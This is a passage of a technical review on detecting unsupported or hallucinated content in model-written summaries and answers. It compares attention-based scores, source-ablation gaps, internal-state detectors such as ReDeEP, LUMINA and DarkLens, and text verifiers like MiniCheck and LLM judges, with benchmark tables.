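The figures are AUROCs. The second measure is high when the same source token gets the most attention at successive steps. The third compares the attention pattern with the patterns for similar sentences that the model translated correctly, so it requires a set of translations known to be good.

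Onyshchuk and colleagues measured more concentrated attention in hallucinated translations than in correct ones, with mean distances of 0.296 and 0.249. This contradicts their description of the method, where they write that low concentration signals a hallucination. The hallucinating decoder also moves its attention less from one step to the next, settling early on a few source positions. ClinTrace instead treats concentrated attention as a good sign and diffuse attention as a bad one. Both can be right for their own models, but a user can't know which way to read concentration without testing it on labelled examples.

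The score did much worse on summaries. The test used AggreFact, a benchmark of labelled summaries by earlier systems, with T5 models reading the text. The comparison is with MiniCheck, a model with 0.8 billion parameters trained to decide whether a document supports a claim. The figures are balanced accuracies, so guessing gives 50%:

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
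| Attention concentration, T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| Attention concentration, Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| MiniCheck | 69.9% | 74.3% | 72.1% |

Even the low figures for attention are too favourable, because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the evaluation set. The CNN and Daily Mail part contains 558 summaries, of which about 57 are unfaithful. With so few unfaithful summaries, the best threshold for a random score would give a balanced accuracy of about 54% on average, and would match or exceed T5-base's 57.2% about one time in eight. If they could also choose whether a high or a low score indicated support, this would happen about one time in four. The T5-base result is therefore compatible with no signal. The 61.4% that Flan-T5-large reached on XSum is much less likely to be due to chance.

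In a stricter test that avoided this problem, a logistic regression trained on the attention features of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries reached 44.2% on XSum, worse than guessing.

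## Why can a model read the right passage and still misreport it?

Attention exposes hallucinated translations better than unfaithful summaries. Onyshchuk and colleagues suggest this is because a translation model ignores the source almost entirely when it hallucinates, whereas a summariser often attends to the right words and then makes claims they don't support. They did not measure this, but a hand count of errors also suggests it.

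In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models from 2023 and 2024, partly on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They checked 100 unsupported statements from the better summarisers by hand. In 83, the model had garbled something in the article. In the other 17, 11 of them from OLMo 7B, it had added an outside fact. Wrong entities and wrong predicates were common. The older systems that Maynez and colleagues studied mostly added outside material, though those systems also summarised different articles.

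A model can add an outside fact without reading the article, but to garble a fact it usually has to read it first.

### Four errors with high source mass

Suppose the Arden article continues:

> Mayor Brandt backed the plan and Councillor Reyes opposed it. The bridge will not be open to cyclists. Accidents at the old crossing fell after the council lowered the speed limit.

A summary could misreport the article in these ways:

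| Error | Summary |
|---|---|
| Swapped entity | Reyes backed the plan. |
| Dropped negation | The bridge will be open to cyclists. |
| Merged date | Work will start on Monday. |
| Overstated cause | The lower speed limit reduced accidents. |

When the model chooses the name in the first summary, a head might put 0.35 of its attention on "Brandt", 0.25 on "Reyes" and 0.10 on the rest of the article. The source mass is 0.70 whichever name the model writes, because the attention pattern is the same for every candidate token. It would also be 0.70 if the weights on the two names were reversed. ClinTrace's groundedness wouldn't distinguish the two names either, since both are in the same sentence.

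When a summary drops a negation, there is no token for the missing word, so there is nothing to score. After "The bridge will", the model wrote "be" when it should have written "not". Every word of the resulting sentence appears in the article, so each can have plenty of attention on its match.

In the summary sentence "Work will start on Monday", the verb comes from one source sentence and the date from another. Both are in the source, but the combination is wrong. A detector could check whether neighbouring tokens are based on the same source sentence, but it would also flag every correct summary sentence that combines details from two.

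The article says that accidents fell after the speed limit changed, but not that the change caused the fall. A model that writes that the change "reduced" accidents has probably attended to "fell after", just as it would for a correct paraphrase.

All four errors concern how the facts relate to one another, which a sum of attention weights doesn't record. *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes these distortions as frequent in summaries. Its metric extracts the relations and treats negated verbs separately.

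### A head that attends to the answer's place

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, show that a model's attention on a passage can stay high while its answer comes from somewhere else. They looked for two circuits (sets of components that produce a given behaviour), one that copies an answer from the passage and one that recalls it from knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

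The researchers collected 1,000 factual questions, such as where the Space Needle is, and had Llama-3-70B write a passage for each. To make a model answer from the passage, they replaced the true answer in it with a similar one, so that the passage put the Space Needle in New York. To make the model answer from memory, they replaced the true answer with a punctuation mark.

They then ran the model on a corrupted version of the question and passage, with the subject and answer replaced. They copied one component's output from that run into the normal run and measured how much probability the model still gave to its original answer. The component's score was 1 minus that probability, so a high score means the answer depends on that component.

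When the answer came from the passage, replacing about ten attention heads together was enough for a score above 0.95 in Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. When the answer came from the model's memory, more than 30 heads had to be replaced to reach a relatively high score, and the feed-forward networks mattered more. The circuits for the two cases had few components in common.

In each model, one head of the copying circuit attended mainly to the answer in the passage. Basu and colleagues use this attribution head to cite the passage behind an answer. When the model answered from memory, the head still attended strongly to the place where the answer should have been. A detector that relied on this head would have indicated that the model was using the passage.

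However, that place held only a punctuation mark, so the head had found the right position but had no answer to read there. The experiment shows that a head can attend strongly to a position without getting the answer from it, but not that a model can read "May" and then write "June". A closer test would use passages where the answer is readable but the model writes a different one.

Basu and colleagues also made the models use the passage. In the three most important attention layers of the copying circuit, they multiplied each head's largest query-key score on the passage by 10. The models then gave the passage's answer to 92% of the questions they had previously answered from memory. Switching off the main feed-forward networks of the memory circuit did the same for 68%. These passages had a punctuation mark in place of the answer, so the models were presumably copying the mark. If so,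 stronger attention made them follow the passage more closely but didn't improve their answers.

### Wrong answers from evidence the model attended to

*SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, using passages that contained the answer. It measured attention at the step that produces the first token of the answer. In the deeper layers, the sentences holding the evidence got much more attention per token than the average for the whole passage, even when the answer was wrong.

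In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model confused two teams. The passage says that the footballer Lars Lunde came on as a substitute when Bayern Munich lost the 1987 European Cup final to FC Porto. Asked which team he played for in that defeat, the model answered FC Porto. When the researchers marked the sentences it had attended to most as important and asked again, it answered Bayern Munich. On the HotpotQA dataset, this method raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of exactly correct answers from 58.9% to 68.5%, while marking the whole passage raised it only to 60.7%. The model had attended to useful sentences but failed to use them properly.

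*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) finds it in models that read text from images, although some attended slightly less to the evidence when they were wrong. These studies compare attention across parts of a source, so they don't show how total attention on the source differs between right and wrong answers.

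The right information can also still be present in the model's last layer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on final-layer vectors from cases where a model had given the wrong value. The classifier recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Huang and colleagues found that when a model answered a question about a passage incorrectly, the correct token was its second to fourth choice in 43% of cases and among its top ten in 66%. Some of those tokens may have ranked high because the model had already learned the answer in training, but in many cases the model evidently came close to writing the correct token.

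For summaries, the nearest evidence comes from Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*. They studied Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth's three tasks together. For each head, they took the 10% of source tokens with the most attention and averaged their last-layer vectors. They then compared this average, *e*, with the last-layer vector *x* of the current token:

external context score = e·x / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

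The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it is high when the text resembles what the head attended to. It was higher on average in truthful responses for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. A low score can mean that a head attended to the wrong place or that the model lost the content afterwards. Sun and colleagues conclude from further analysis that the loss was the more important cause. The later feed-forward networks also changed the next-word probabilities more in hallucinated responses than in truthful ones, which they interpret as parametric knowledge displacing what the heads had retrieved.

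*AgenticSum* (2026), which presents a system for clinical summaries, measures attention on the source for each passage of a summary. It states that this attention doesn't directly determine whether the source supports the passage, so a separate step checks whether the source entails the passage.

### Supported text with little attention on the source

The opposite error is giving a supported passage a low score. The simplest case is grammatical words such as "a", which depend little on the source. Averaging over a sentence doesn't remove their effect, because some sentences contain more of them than others.

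Attention is harder to interpret when a summary paraphrases its source. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work by Feucht and colleagues, which found that models copy in two ways. Some heads match exact tokens, while others attend to the end of a word and copy its meaning, as in translation and paraphrase. A model that turns "footbridge" into "pedestrian bridge" may therefore still attend to the source, but if only a few heads do this, averaging attention over all heads will hide it.

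Synthesis can lower ClinTrace's groundedness without lowering source mass. Suppose a summary says "The plan divided the council" and draws equally on five source sentences, with 0.06 of the averaged attention on each. Its source mass is 0.30, the same as for a summary sentence with all 0.30 on one source sentence, but its groundedness is 0.06 instead of 0.30. Source mass can also fall if the model has already combined the facts at an earlier summary position and reads them from there.

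A system that withholds low-scoring sentences could therefore remove good syntheses and keep sentences that repeat the source.

### Does the score reward copying?

Retrieval heads put their largest attention weight on the word the model is copying, so copied text should tend to get a high attention score, at least in those heads. Copied text also tends to be faithful, because a sentence taken whole from an article rarely misstates it. An attention score could therefore predict support fairly well by detecting copying.

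Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how closely faithfulness is related to copying. They defined coverage as the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source. They sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a dataset for writing headlines from an article's first sentence, into four groups by coverage. They trained a copy of the summariser BART on each group, and three people judged each headline for a sample of 200 articles.

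The four models form a curve that shows how much faithfulness comes from copying alone. A method improves on this only if it lies above the curve. The last column estimates the curve at each method's coverage by drawing straight lines between the four models:

| Model | Coverage | Judged faithful | Curve at same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
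| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| All training data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE-based training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts poorly, and DAE-based training leaves out words that a factuality checker rejects. Both score three to four points higher than the model trained on all the data, but neither lies above the curve. The selector built by Ladhak and colleagues does, and it works by picking the least extractive headline that a trained checker accepts. So a summary can be faithful without copying, although the two usually go together.

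The same figures show how well copying alone could predict support. A detector that used only which of the four models wrote each headline, and scored the less extractive models' headlines as less likely to be supported, would have an AUROC of about 0.62. That is within the range of many attention results on news summaries. These models were trained to differ, so the amount of copying would vary less among summaries from a single model, but the coverage of each sentence would be more informative than a model's average.

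The earlier comparisons with simple text matching fit this explanation. Text matching did almost as well as Marfurt and Henderson's method on one dataset, and about as well as ClinTrace or better on clinical summaries. These results don't prove that the attention scores measured copying.

A controlled test needs text in which copying and support vary independently:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
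| Copied words | Work will start in May. | Work will start on Monday. |
| New words | Councillors approved a pedestrian bridge. | Councillors rejected a pedestrian bridge. |

A score that measures support should rank the left column above the right in both rows, while one that measures copying would rank the top row above the bottom. With real summaries, researchers could group sentences with similar coverage and copied phrases of similar length, compute the AUROC within each group, and compare it with that of a detector that uses only those two features. They would also have to compare sentences at similar positions, because a summary may contain more copied text at its start than at its end.

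### Must attention explain the output?

Researchers disputed whether attention explains what a model does before they used it to check summaries. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, trained on tasks such as text classification. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. For many texts, they could also construct very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. They argued that if another pattern gives the same output, the original pattern is not *the* explanation.

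Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed those weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so no trained model had produced them. On some datasets, equal weights on all words worked about as well as learned ones, which made those tasks weak tests of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They then used each model's weights to guide a simpler network, and the original weights usually helped it more than the alternatives. They concluded that a second possible explanation doesn't rule out the first, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation.

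*Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) cites both papers and takes the middle position that attention weights are not faithful explanations but do show how a model routes information.

The dispute has little direct bearing on source mass. In those classifiers, attention covered only the input text, so the source mass would always have been 1, however the weight was distributed among the words. The experiments are more relevant to ClinTrace's citations, which depend on where in the source the weight falls.

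Low source mass could also be a useful warning even if it never caused a mistake, provided that it reliably accompanied mistakes. But an explanation of why they occur together would give some reason to expect the association to hold for a new model or kind of document. Without one, users have to test it each time. Volodichev and colleagues found poor transfer between question sets, which shows that the association may not hold.

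### What happens when researchers change the attention

If low attention on the source causes errors, raising it should prevent some of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, tested this with a method called GAME. It works on eight tokens at a time:

1. The model writes a chunk, and a classifier trained on lookback ratios scores it.
2. If the score is too low, the gradient of the classifier shows for each head whether more or less attention on the context would raise it.
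3. GAME adjusts the query-key scores of each head in that direction and the model rewrites the chunk.
4. If no version passes after several attempts, GAME keeps the one with the highest score.

These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4o judging the summaries:

| Method | XSum summaries without hallucination | Natural Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 49.0% | 71.2% |
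| Same edit in every head | 53.9% | 71.7% |
| Direction chosen for each head | 59.0% | 73.2% |
| Lookback Lens, choosing among samples | 58.3% | 74.2% |

Editing attention changed how often the summaries were faithful, so attention affects faithfulness. The gains were smaller in other tests, from 21.4% to 23.2% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and from 50.4% to 52.3% for Phi-3-mini on XSum.

The results don't show that the gains came from more attention on the source. About half of the gain on XSum came from choosing a direction for each head, which allows GAME to reduce attention on the context in some heads. Lookback Lens did almost as well on XSum without editing attention, though it took seven times as long. Wang and colleagues found that editing attention too strongly made the model write nonsense.

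The formula for the edit raises a further doubt. In a head where GAME increases attention on the context, the new query-key score at position *i* is

sᵢ + η / i

where η sets the strength. Position 1 is the start of the input, so at strength 1 the edit multiplies the first token's weight by 2.7 before normalisation, the 20th token's by 1.05 and the 100th token's by only 1.01. In many heads, the first token is an attention sink. Take the idle head from the earlier example, with 0.80 of its attention on the first token, 0.12 on the source and 0.08 on the summary. The edit would raise the first token's share to about 0.92 and lower the source mass to 0.05. An alternative that boosted all context positions equally reached only 54.3% on XSum. The better version may therefore have worked by making some heads less active instead of making them read more of the article.

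Edits that make summaries more faithful could also make them more extractive, so a fair test would compare edited and unedited summaries at the same coverage. Even if an edit improved faithfulness purely by raising source mass, that would not validate the score as a detector, because a detector relies on attention differing between supported and unsupported text without any edit.

In one task, models put more attention on the relevant text when they answered wrongly. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked whether the speaker believes X. The right answer is always yes, but models often said no when X was false. For false claims, Nguyen and Salim measured how much of the last prompt token's attention went to X, averaged over all heads and layers. This share was higher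 for wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was significant in nine of them after correcting for the length of the claim.

Reducing this attention raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on true and false claims combined from 73.9% to 82.4%, but had little or no clear benefit in the other nine models. An instruction not to check facts worked more broadly. For statements with "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", it raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%. The models had been judging whether the claim was true, when the question was only whether the speaker believed it.

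## Which other measures track support better, and at what cost?

Attention weights show where a model looks when it chooses a token. To test whether the source affected the choice, one can take the source away and see whether the same words become less likely. The summary stays fixed, and an open model computes the probability of each token twice, once with the article in the prompt and once without. For a sentence of L tokens, the score is the average difference in log-probability:

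gap = (1/L) Σₜ [log p(token t | source, earlier text) − log p(token t | earlier text)]

With invented probabilities for four tokens in summaries of the Arden article, the differences are:

| Token | With the article | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May", after "start work on a footbridge in" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| "June" in the same place | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| "qvist", after "Lind" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
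| "traffic", after "to ease" | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.30 |

The article makes "May" sixteen times as likely and "June" slightly less likely. Attention weights at the step that produces the word can't distinguish the two, but the gap can, because it uses the probability of each word.

The last two rows show how the gap can fail. The article supports "qvist", but the model can guess it from "Lind" alone. The article doesn't mention traffic, but it does mention a bridge, which makes "traffic" a likelier guess. The gap therefore ranks an unsupported word far above a supported one. It measures how much the source changes the model's prediction, and the source changes it little when the model can already guess the supported word.

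### Removing different things for different words

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Source Ablation for Faithful Summarization*, tried to reduce the problem of words that merely fit the topic. Their metric, MUFASSA, alters the article differently depending on the type of word being tested. It masks all the article's names to test names in the summary, and shuffles the article's words to test verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions. For most other content words, it removes the whole article. Scoring a summary takes four passes through summarisers trained for the purpose, one with the original article and one with each alteration.

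In one of their examples, a summary mentions "Scottish Labour leader Kezia Dugdale", who "will make decisions" about her party's future. Cao and colleagues treat "make" as supported and "Kezia" as unsupported:

| Token | Original article | Altered article | Empty article |
|---|---|---|---|
| "make" | 0.168 | 0.008 (shuffled) | 0.115 |
| "Kezia" | 0.924 | 0.949 (names masked) | 0.730 |

MUFASSA subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms, which gives 0.160 for "make" and −0.025 for "Kezia". The summariser could produce "Kezia" without the names in the article. It is the politician's real first name, so the addition is factual but unfaithful. Removing the whole article would have given 0.053 and 0.194, wrongly ranking "Kezia" higher. Log-probabilities with the whole article removed would have given the right order, but only narrowly, at 0.38 and 0.24.

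On AggreFact, MUFASSA had a mean AUROC of 0.670, compared with 0.661 for the empty article alone and 0.616 for the probability of the summary without removal. Almost all the benefit came from XSum, where removal raised the AUROC from 0.547 to 0.648. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the AUROC rose only from 0.685 to 0.692.

### Which part of the source mattered

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete parts of the source to find the sentences that led a model to write a statement:

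1. They delete a random selection of source sentences and compute the probability *p* of the statement. They repeat this at least 32 times.
2. They convert each probability to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. They fit a linear model that predicts this number from the sentences that remain, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A sentence's weight is its score.

If deleting "Work will start in May and cost two million euros" lowers the probability of "May" from 0.80 to 0.05, the log-odds of "May" fall from 1.39 to −2.94, so the sentence gets a weight of about 4.3. If the article gave the month in two sentences, deleting either one alone would change nothing, but random selections remove both about a quarter of the time, so each would get about half that weight.

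Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite scores with attention averaged over all heads, on news summaries and two question-answering datasets. They deleted the source sentences that each method scored highest and measured how much less likely the generated statement became. Averaged attention did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* cites this inconsistency as a reason to learn a separate weight for each head.

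A sentence can cause a statement without supporting it. If a model wrongly writes "June" based on the sentence about May, ContextCite should still point to that sentence. This helps someone trace the error, but it means a high score is not evidence of support.

### A test on single sentences

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested the gap on 600 responses from RAGTruth. Six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of which had written the responses, computed the probabilities. Bouke kept each source document entirely in either the development or the test data, which avoids the overlap that can inflate results for detectors trained on sliding windows.

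The gap had an AUROC between 0.717 and 0.745, depending on the scoring model. Perplexity, which uses only the probabilities with the source present, scored between 0.597 and 0.666, and length scored about 0.55. The smallest scoring model did almost as well as the largest and takes less compute.

Averaging over a whole response weakened the score, as it does for attention. With the 14-billion-parameter model, scoring each sentence by its own gap instead of the response's average gap raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.745. The lowest sentence gap was better than the average at identifying responses with at least one error (0.814 versus 0.736).

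Bouke also trained a classifier on the gap, the effects of deleting each fifth of the source, perplexity and length. It scored 0.773 overall and 0.775 on summaries, but the summary score has an uncertainty range of 0.71 to 0.84, and the test summaries had only 37 unsupported sentences. It detected contradictions (0.777) and additions (0.770) about equally well. The attention-based detectors with separate scores for the two kinds did much worse on contradictions.

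The gap scored lowest on RAGBench, a collection of short answers to questions, at 0.603. Bouke argues that a model can often answer such questions from memory, so removing the source changes little even when the answer is supported. Truncation may also have contributed, since it affected about a quarter of the RAGBench cases. A model is less able to guess what a summary of an unfamiliar article will say, but summaries of well-known events could have the same problem.

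### Reading against remembering

A detector can also look inside the model, without changing the input, for signs that it is using the source or its own stored knowledge. ReDeEP, by Sun and colleagues, combines a score for use of the source with a score for use of stored knowledge. The first is the external context score described earlier, which compares the generated text with the source tokens that a head attends to. ReDeEP computes it mainly from copying heads, whose weight matrices tend to pass on the identity of the token they attend to.

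The second score measures how much the feed-forward networks change the prediction. Sun and colleagues convert the model's internal vector into next-word probabilities just before and just after each feed-forward network, then compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. They treat a large change as a sign of parametric knowledge. The hallucination score for a token is

α × (sum of feed-forward changes in selected layers) − β × (sum of context scores in selected heads)

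where α and β are positive weights fitted to labelled data.

The divergence measures how much the probabilities change, but not in which direction. Suppose "May" and "June" are the only possible words, and a feed-forward network changes their probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is 0.046, and it would be the same if the network made the reverse change. The same divergence can therefore result from correcting an error or introducing one.

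Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found evidence against treating feed-forward activity as a warning. They studied the citation numbers that two Llama models added to long reports, and checked whether the cited document supported the sentence. FACTUM uses four measurements:

- how closely the citation token's vector resembles the source content attended to
- how much attention goes to the first token
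- how long a vector the feed-forward network adds
- whether the attention heads and the feed-forward network push the model's vector in the same direction

Correct citations tended to have longer feed-forward vectors, which Dassen and colleagues interpret as stored knowledge confirming what the model had read. They also had more attention on the first token in the heads studied. This leaves less attention for the source, the opposite of what the attention hypothesis predicts. With logistic regression, FACTUM's AUROC was 0.715 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.737 for the 8-billion one, against 0.668 and 0.536 for ReDeEP's two scores. These results don't establish how feed-forward activity behaves in summaries, because they concern citation numbers, include only about 100 wrong ones per model, and use vector length rather than ReDeEP's divergence.

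Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid choosing heads and layers. To measure use of the source, they run the model a second time with a random document in its place and compare the two sets of next-token probabilities:

context score = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here *a* and *a′* are tokens sampled from the model's probabilities with the real document, *b* and *b′* are tokens sampled from its probabilities with the random document, and *k* is the similarity of two tokens' embeddings, from 0 to 1. For example, the model might be certain to write "May" with the real document and "June" with the random one. If the similarity of those words is 0.9, the score is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. If the second word were "council", with a similarity of 0.5 to "May", the score would be 1. The score is therefore low when only the month changes, even though the wrong month could make the summary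 false.

LUMINA's second score is high when the model settles on its most likely next token only in late layers. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign of internal knowledge, though a difficult inference from the source might also need many layers.

DarkLens, by Kuleshova and colleagues, needs neither a second document nor attention weights. It measures use of the source by the proportion of the model's vector that lies in the dark space, whose directions barely affect next-word scores:

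dark matter ratio = ‖dark part of h‖ / ‖h‖

A high ratio suggests that the model is using the source. DarkLens subtracts a multiple of this ratio from ReDeEP's feed-forward score. The DarkLens and LUMINA scores, like attention at the producing step, would be the same for "May" and "June".

### Low scores on summaries

In October 2026, Kuleshova and colleagues compared these detectors on whole summaries. The table shows the range of AUROCs over three models for CNN and Daily Mail and six for XSum:

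| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| DarkLens | 0.58–0.66 | 0.65–0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.57–0.63 | 0.60–0.69 |
| LUMINA | 0.54–0.64 | 0.54–0.62 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.56–0.65 | 0.57–0.69 |

All of these are low. If the scores of supported and unsupported summaries are normally distributed with equal spread, then at an AUROC of 0.65, a threshold that catches half of the unsupported summaries would also flag about 29% of the supported ones. If 30% of summaries were unsupported, which is typical of the XSum data here, fewer than half of the flags would be correct.

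The last row is the model's average uncertainty, which doesn't separate the influence of the source from that of the model's memory. On average, it does as well as ReDeEP on XSum and as well as DarkLens on CNN and Daily Mail. Separating source from memory has therefore brought only a modest gain on summaries, although DarkLens leads on XSum for five of the six models.

ReDeEP and LUMINA looked much better in their original tests on RAGTruth. Sun and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82 for ReDeEP, and Yeh and colleagues reported 0.74 to 0.86 for LUMINA, but both teams pooled summaries with question answering and descriptions written from structured data. These tasks have different error rates, so a score can do well by distinguishing the tasks. In Bouke's test data, 18% of sentences in the descriptions were unsupported, compared with 11% in answers and 9% in summaries. Ranking sentences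 by task alone would give an AUROC of about 0.60. Yeh and colleagues also found that LUMINA's internal-knowledge score was higher for descriptions than for summaries, so pooling could raise its AUROC.

### Using another model as the reader

For a closed model, we can again run an open-weight model as a proxy on the source and the finished summary. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested seven proxy models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They extracted 18 kinds of signal, including each head's attention on the source, and trained classifiers on 72,135 labelled examples.

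On RAGTruth, the best AUROC for each reader was between 0.81 and 0.84, so a small reader did almost as well as a large one. Singh and colleagues compare these scores with 0.733 for ReDeEP, but that figure covers only text by Llama 2 7B, while their own test mixes text from six models. They also report results for each writing model, including 0.849 for GPT-4. But their data didn't record which model wrote which text, so they used artificial groups, and these results don't measure how well the method works on GPT-4's output.

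One of the 18 signals is the score of a separate text verifier, so the result doesn't come from the reader's internals alone. In one of the classifiers, the heads' attention on the source together accounted for about half of the feature importance. Using labels to weight the heads raised the AUROC by 0.43 to 0.52 over their plain average. A gain of 0.52 is possible only if the average scored below 0.5, so some of the improvement probably came from reversing the direction of the average.

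The classifiers did worse on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they hadn't trained on. Their balanced accuracy was 67.1% to 69.9%, compared with 75.0% for MiniCheck. Singh and colleagues blame the length of the sources. They had cut the training sources to 1,200 characters, while those in the benchmark averaged about 3,000. Depending on the reader, six to nine signals reversed direction on the new data.

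### Checking the text itself

In the test by Onyshchuk and colleagues, the verifier MiniCheck easily outperformed the concentration of cross-attention. Verifiers of this kind compare each statement with the source and don't use information about how the summary was generated. They can therefore check "Reyes backed the plan" against the sentence about Brandt and Reyes. A general language model can do the same if it is prompted to judge whether the source supports each sentence.

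Bouke ran both kinds of check on the same RAGTruth sentences as the gap and estimated how much computation each needs:

| Method | Billion operations per sentence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, reading the whole source | 717 | 0.831 |
| Trained classifier with gap and deletions, 14-billion-parameter model | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| Judge with 14 billion parameters | 20,376 | 0.853 |

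Computing the gap on a small model costs about 1/47 as much as running the judge, but MiniCheck costs less than twice as much as the gap and is far more accurate. The gap's advantage is that it needs no verifier trained on labelled examples, which may matter in a language or field that existing verifiers handle badly. Combining the gap's features with the judge or with whole-source MiniCheck did not significantly improve results on RAGTruth, and on meeting summaries, adding them to the judge lowered its AUROC from 0.881 to 0.851.

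MiniCheck's score fell to 0.792 when it read the source in five separate parts, perhaps because some summary sentences combine facts from several parts. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B checked its own answers to questions better when given only the sentences ContextCite had selected than when given the whole context.

The judge in Bouke's test was small by the standards of late 2026, so stronger models probably do better. A judge still needs testing against human labels. Many of the attention studies used a language model's judgments as the correct answers, so they can't show that an attention score is more accurate than that model.

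### Cost and accuracy compared

The table compares accuracy only within each benchmark. Neither Bouke nor Kuleshova and colleagues tested source mass or the lookback ratio, so the figures don't show how those scores compare with the alternatives.

| Method | Access needed | Extra passes | Labelled data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TofuEval meeting summaries (AUROC per sentence)** | | | | |
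| Gap | Token probabilities from any open model | 2 | Only to set a threshold | 0.700 |
| ContextCite | Token probabilities from any open model | 32 or more | Only to set a threshold | 0.699 |
| MiniCheck | Text only | At least 1 per sentence, small verifier | To train the verifier | 0.788 |
| Judge, 14 billion parameters | Text only | 1 per sentence | Only to set a threshold | 0.881 |
| **XSum (AUROC per summary, mean of six models)** | | | | |
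| ReDeEP | Attention weights and internal vectors | None | To choose heads, layers and weights | 0.63 |
| LUMINA | Internal vectors and token probabilities | 1, with a random document | Only to set a threshold | 0.58 |
| DarkLens | Internal vectors | None | To choose layers and weights | 0.67 |
| **LLM-AggreFact (balanced accuracy)** | | | | |
| Best proxy reader, 9 billion parameters | Text, plus the reader's internals | 1, plus a text verifier | 72,135 examples | 69.9% |
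| MiniCheck | Text only | At least 1 per statement, small verifier | To train the verifier | 75.0% |
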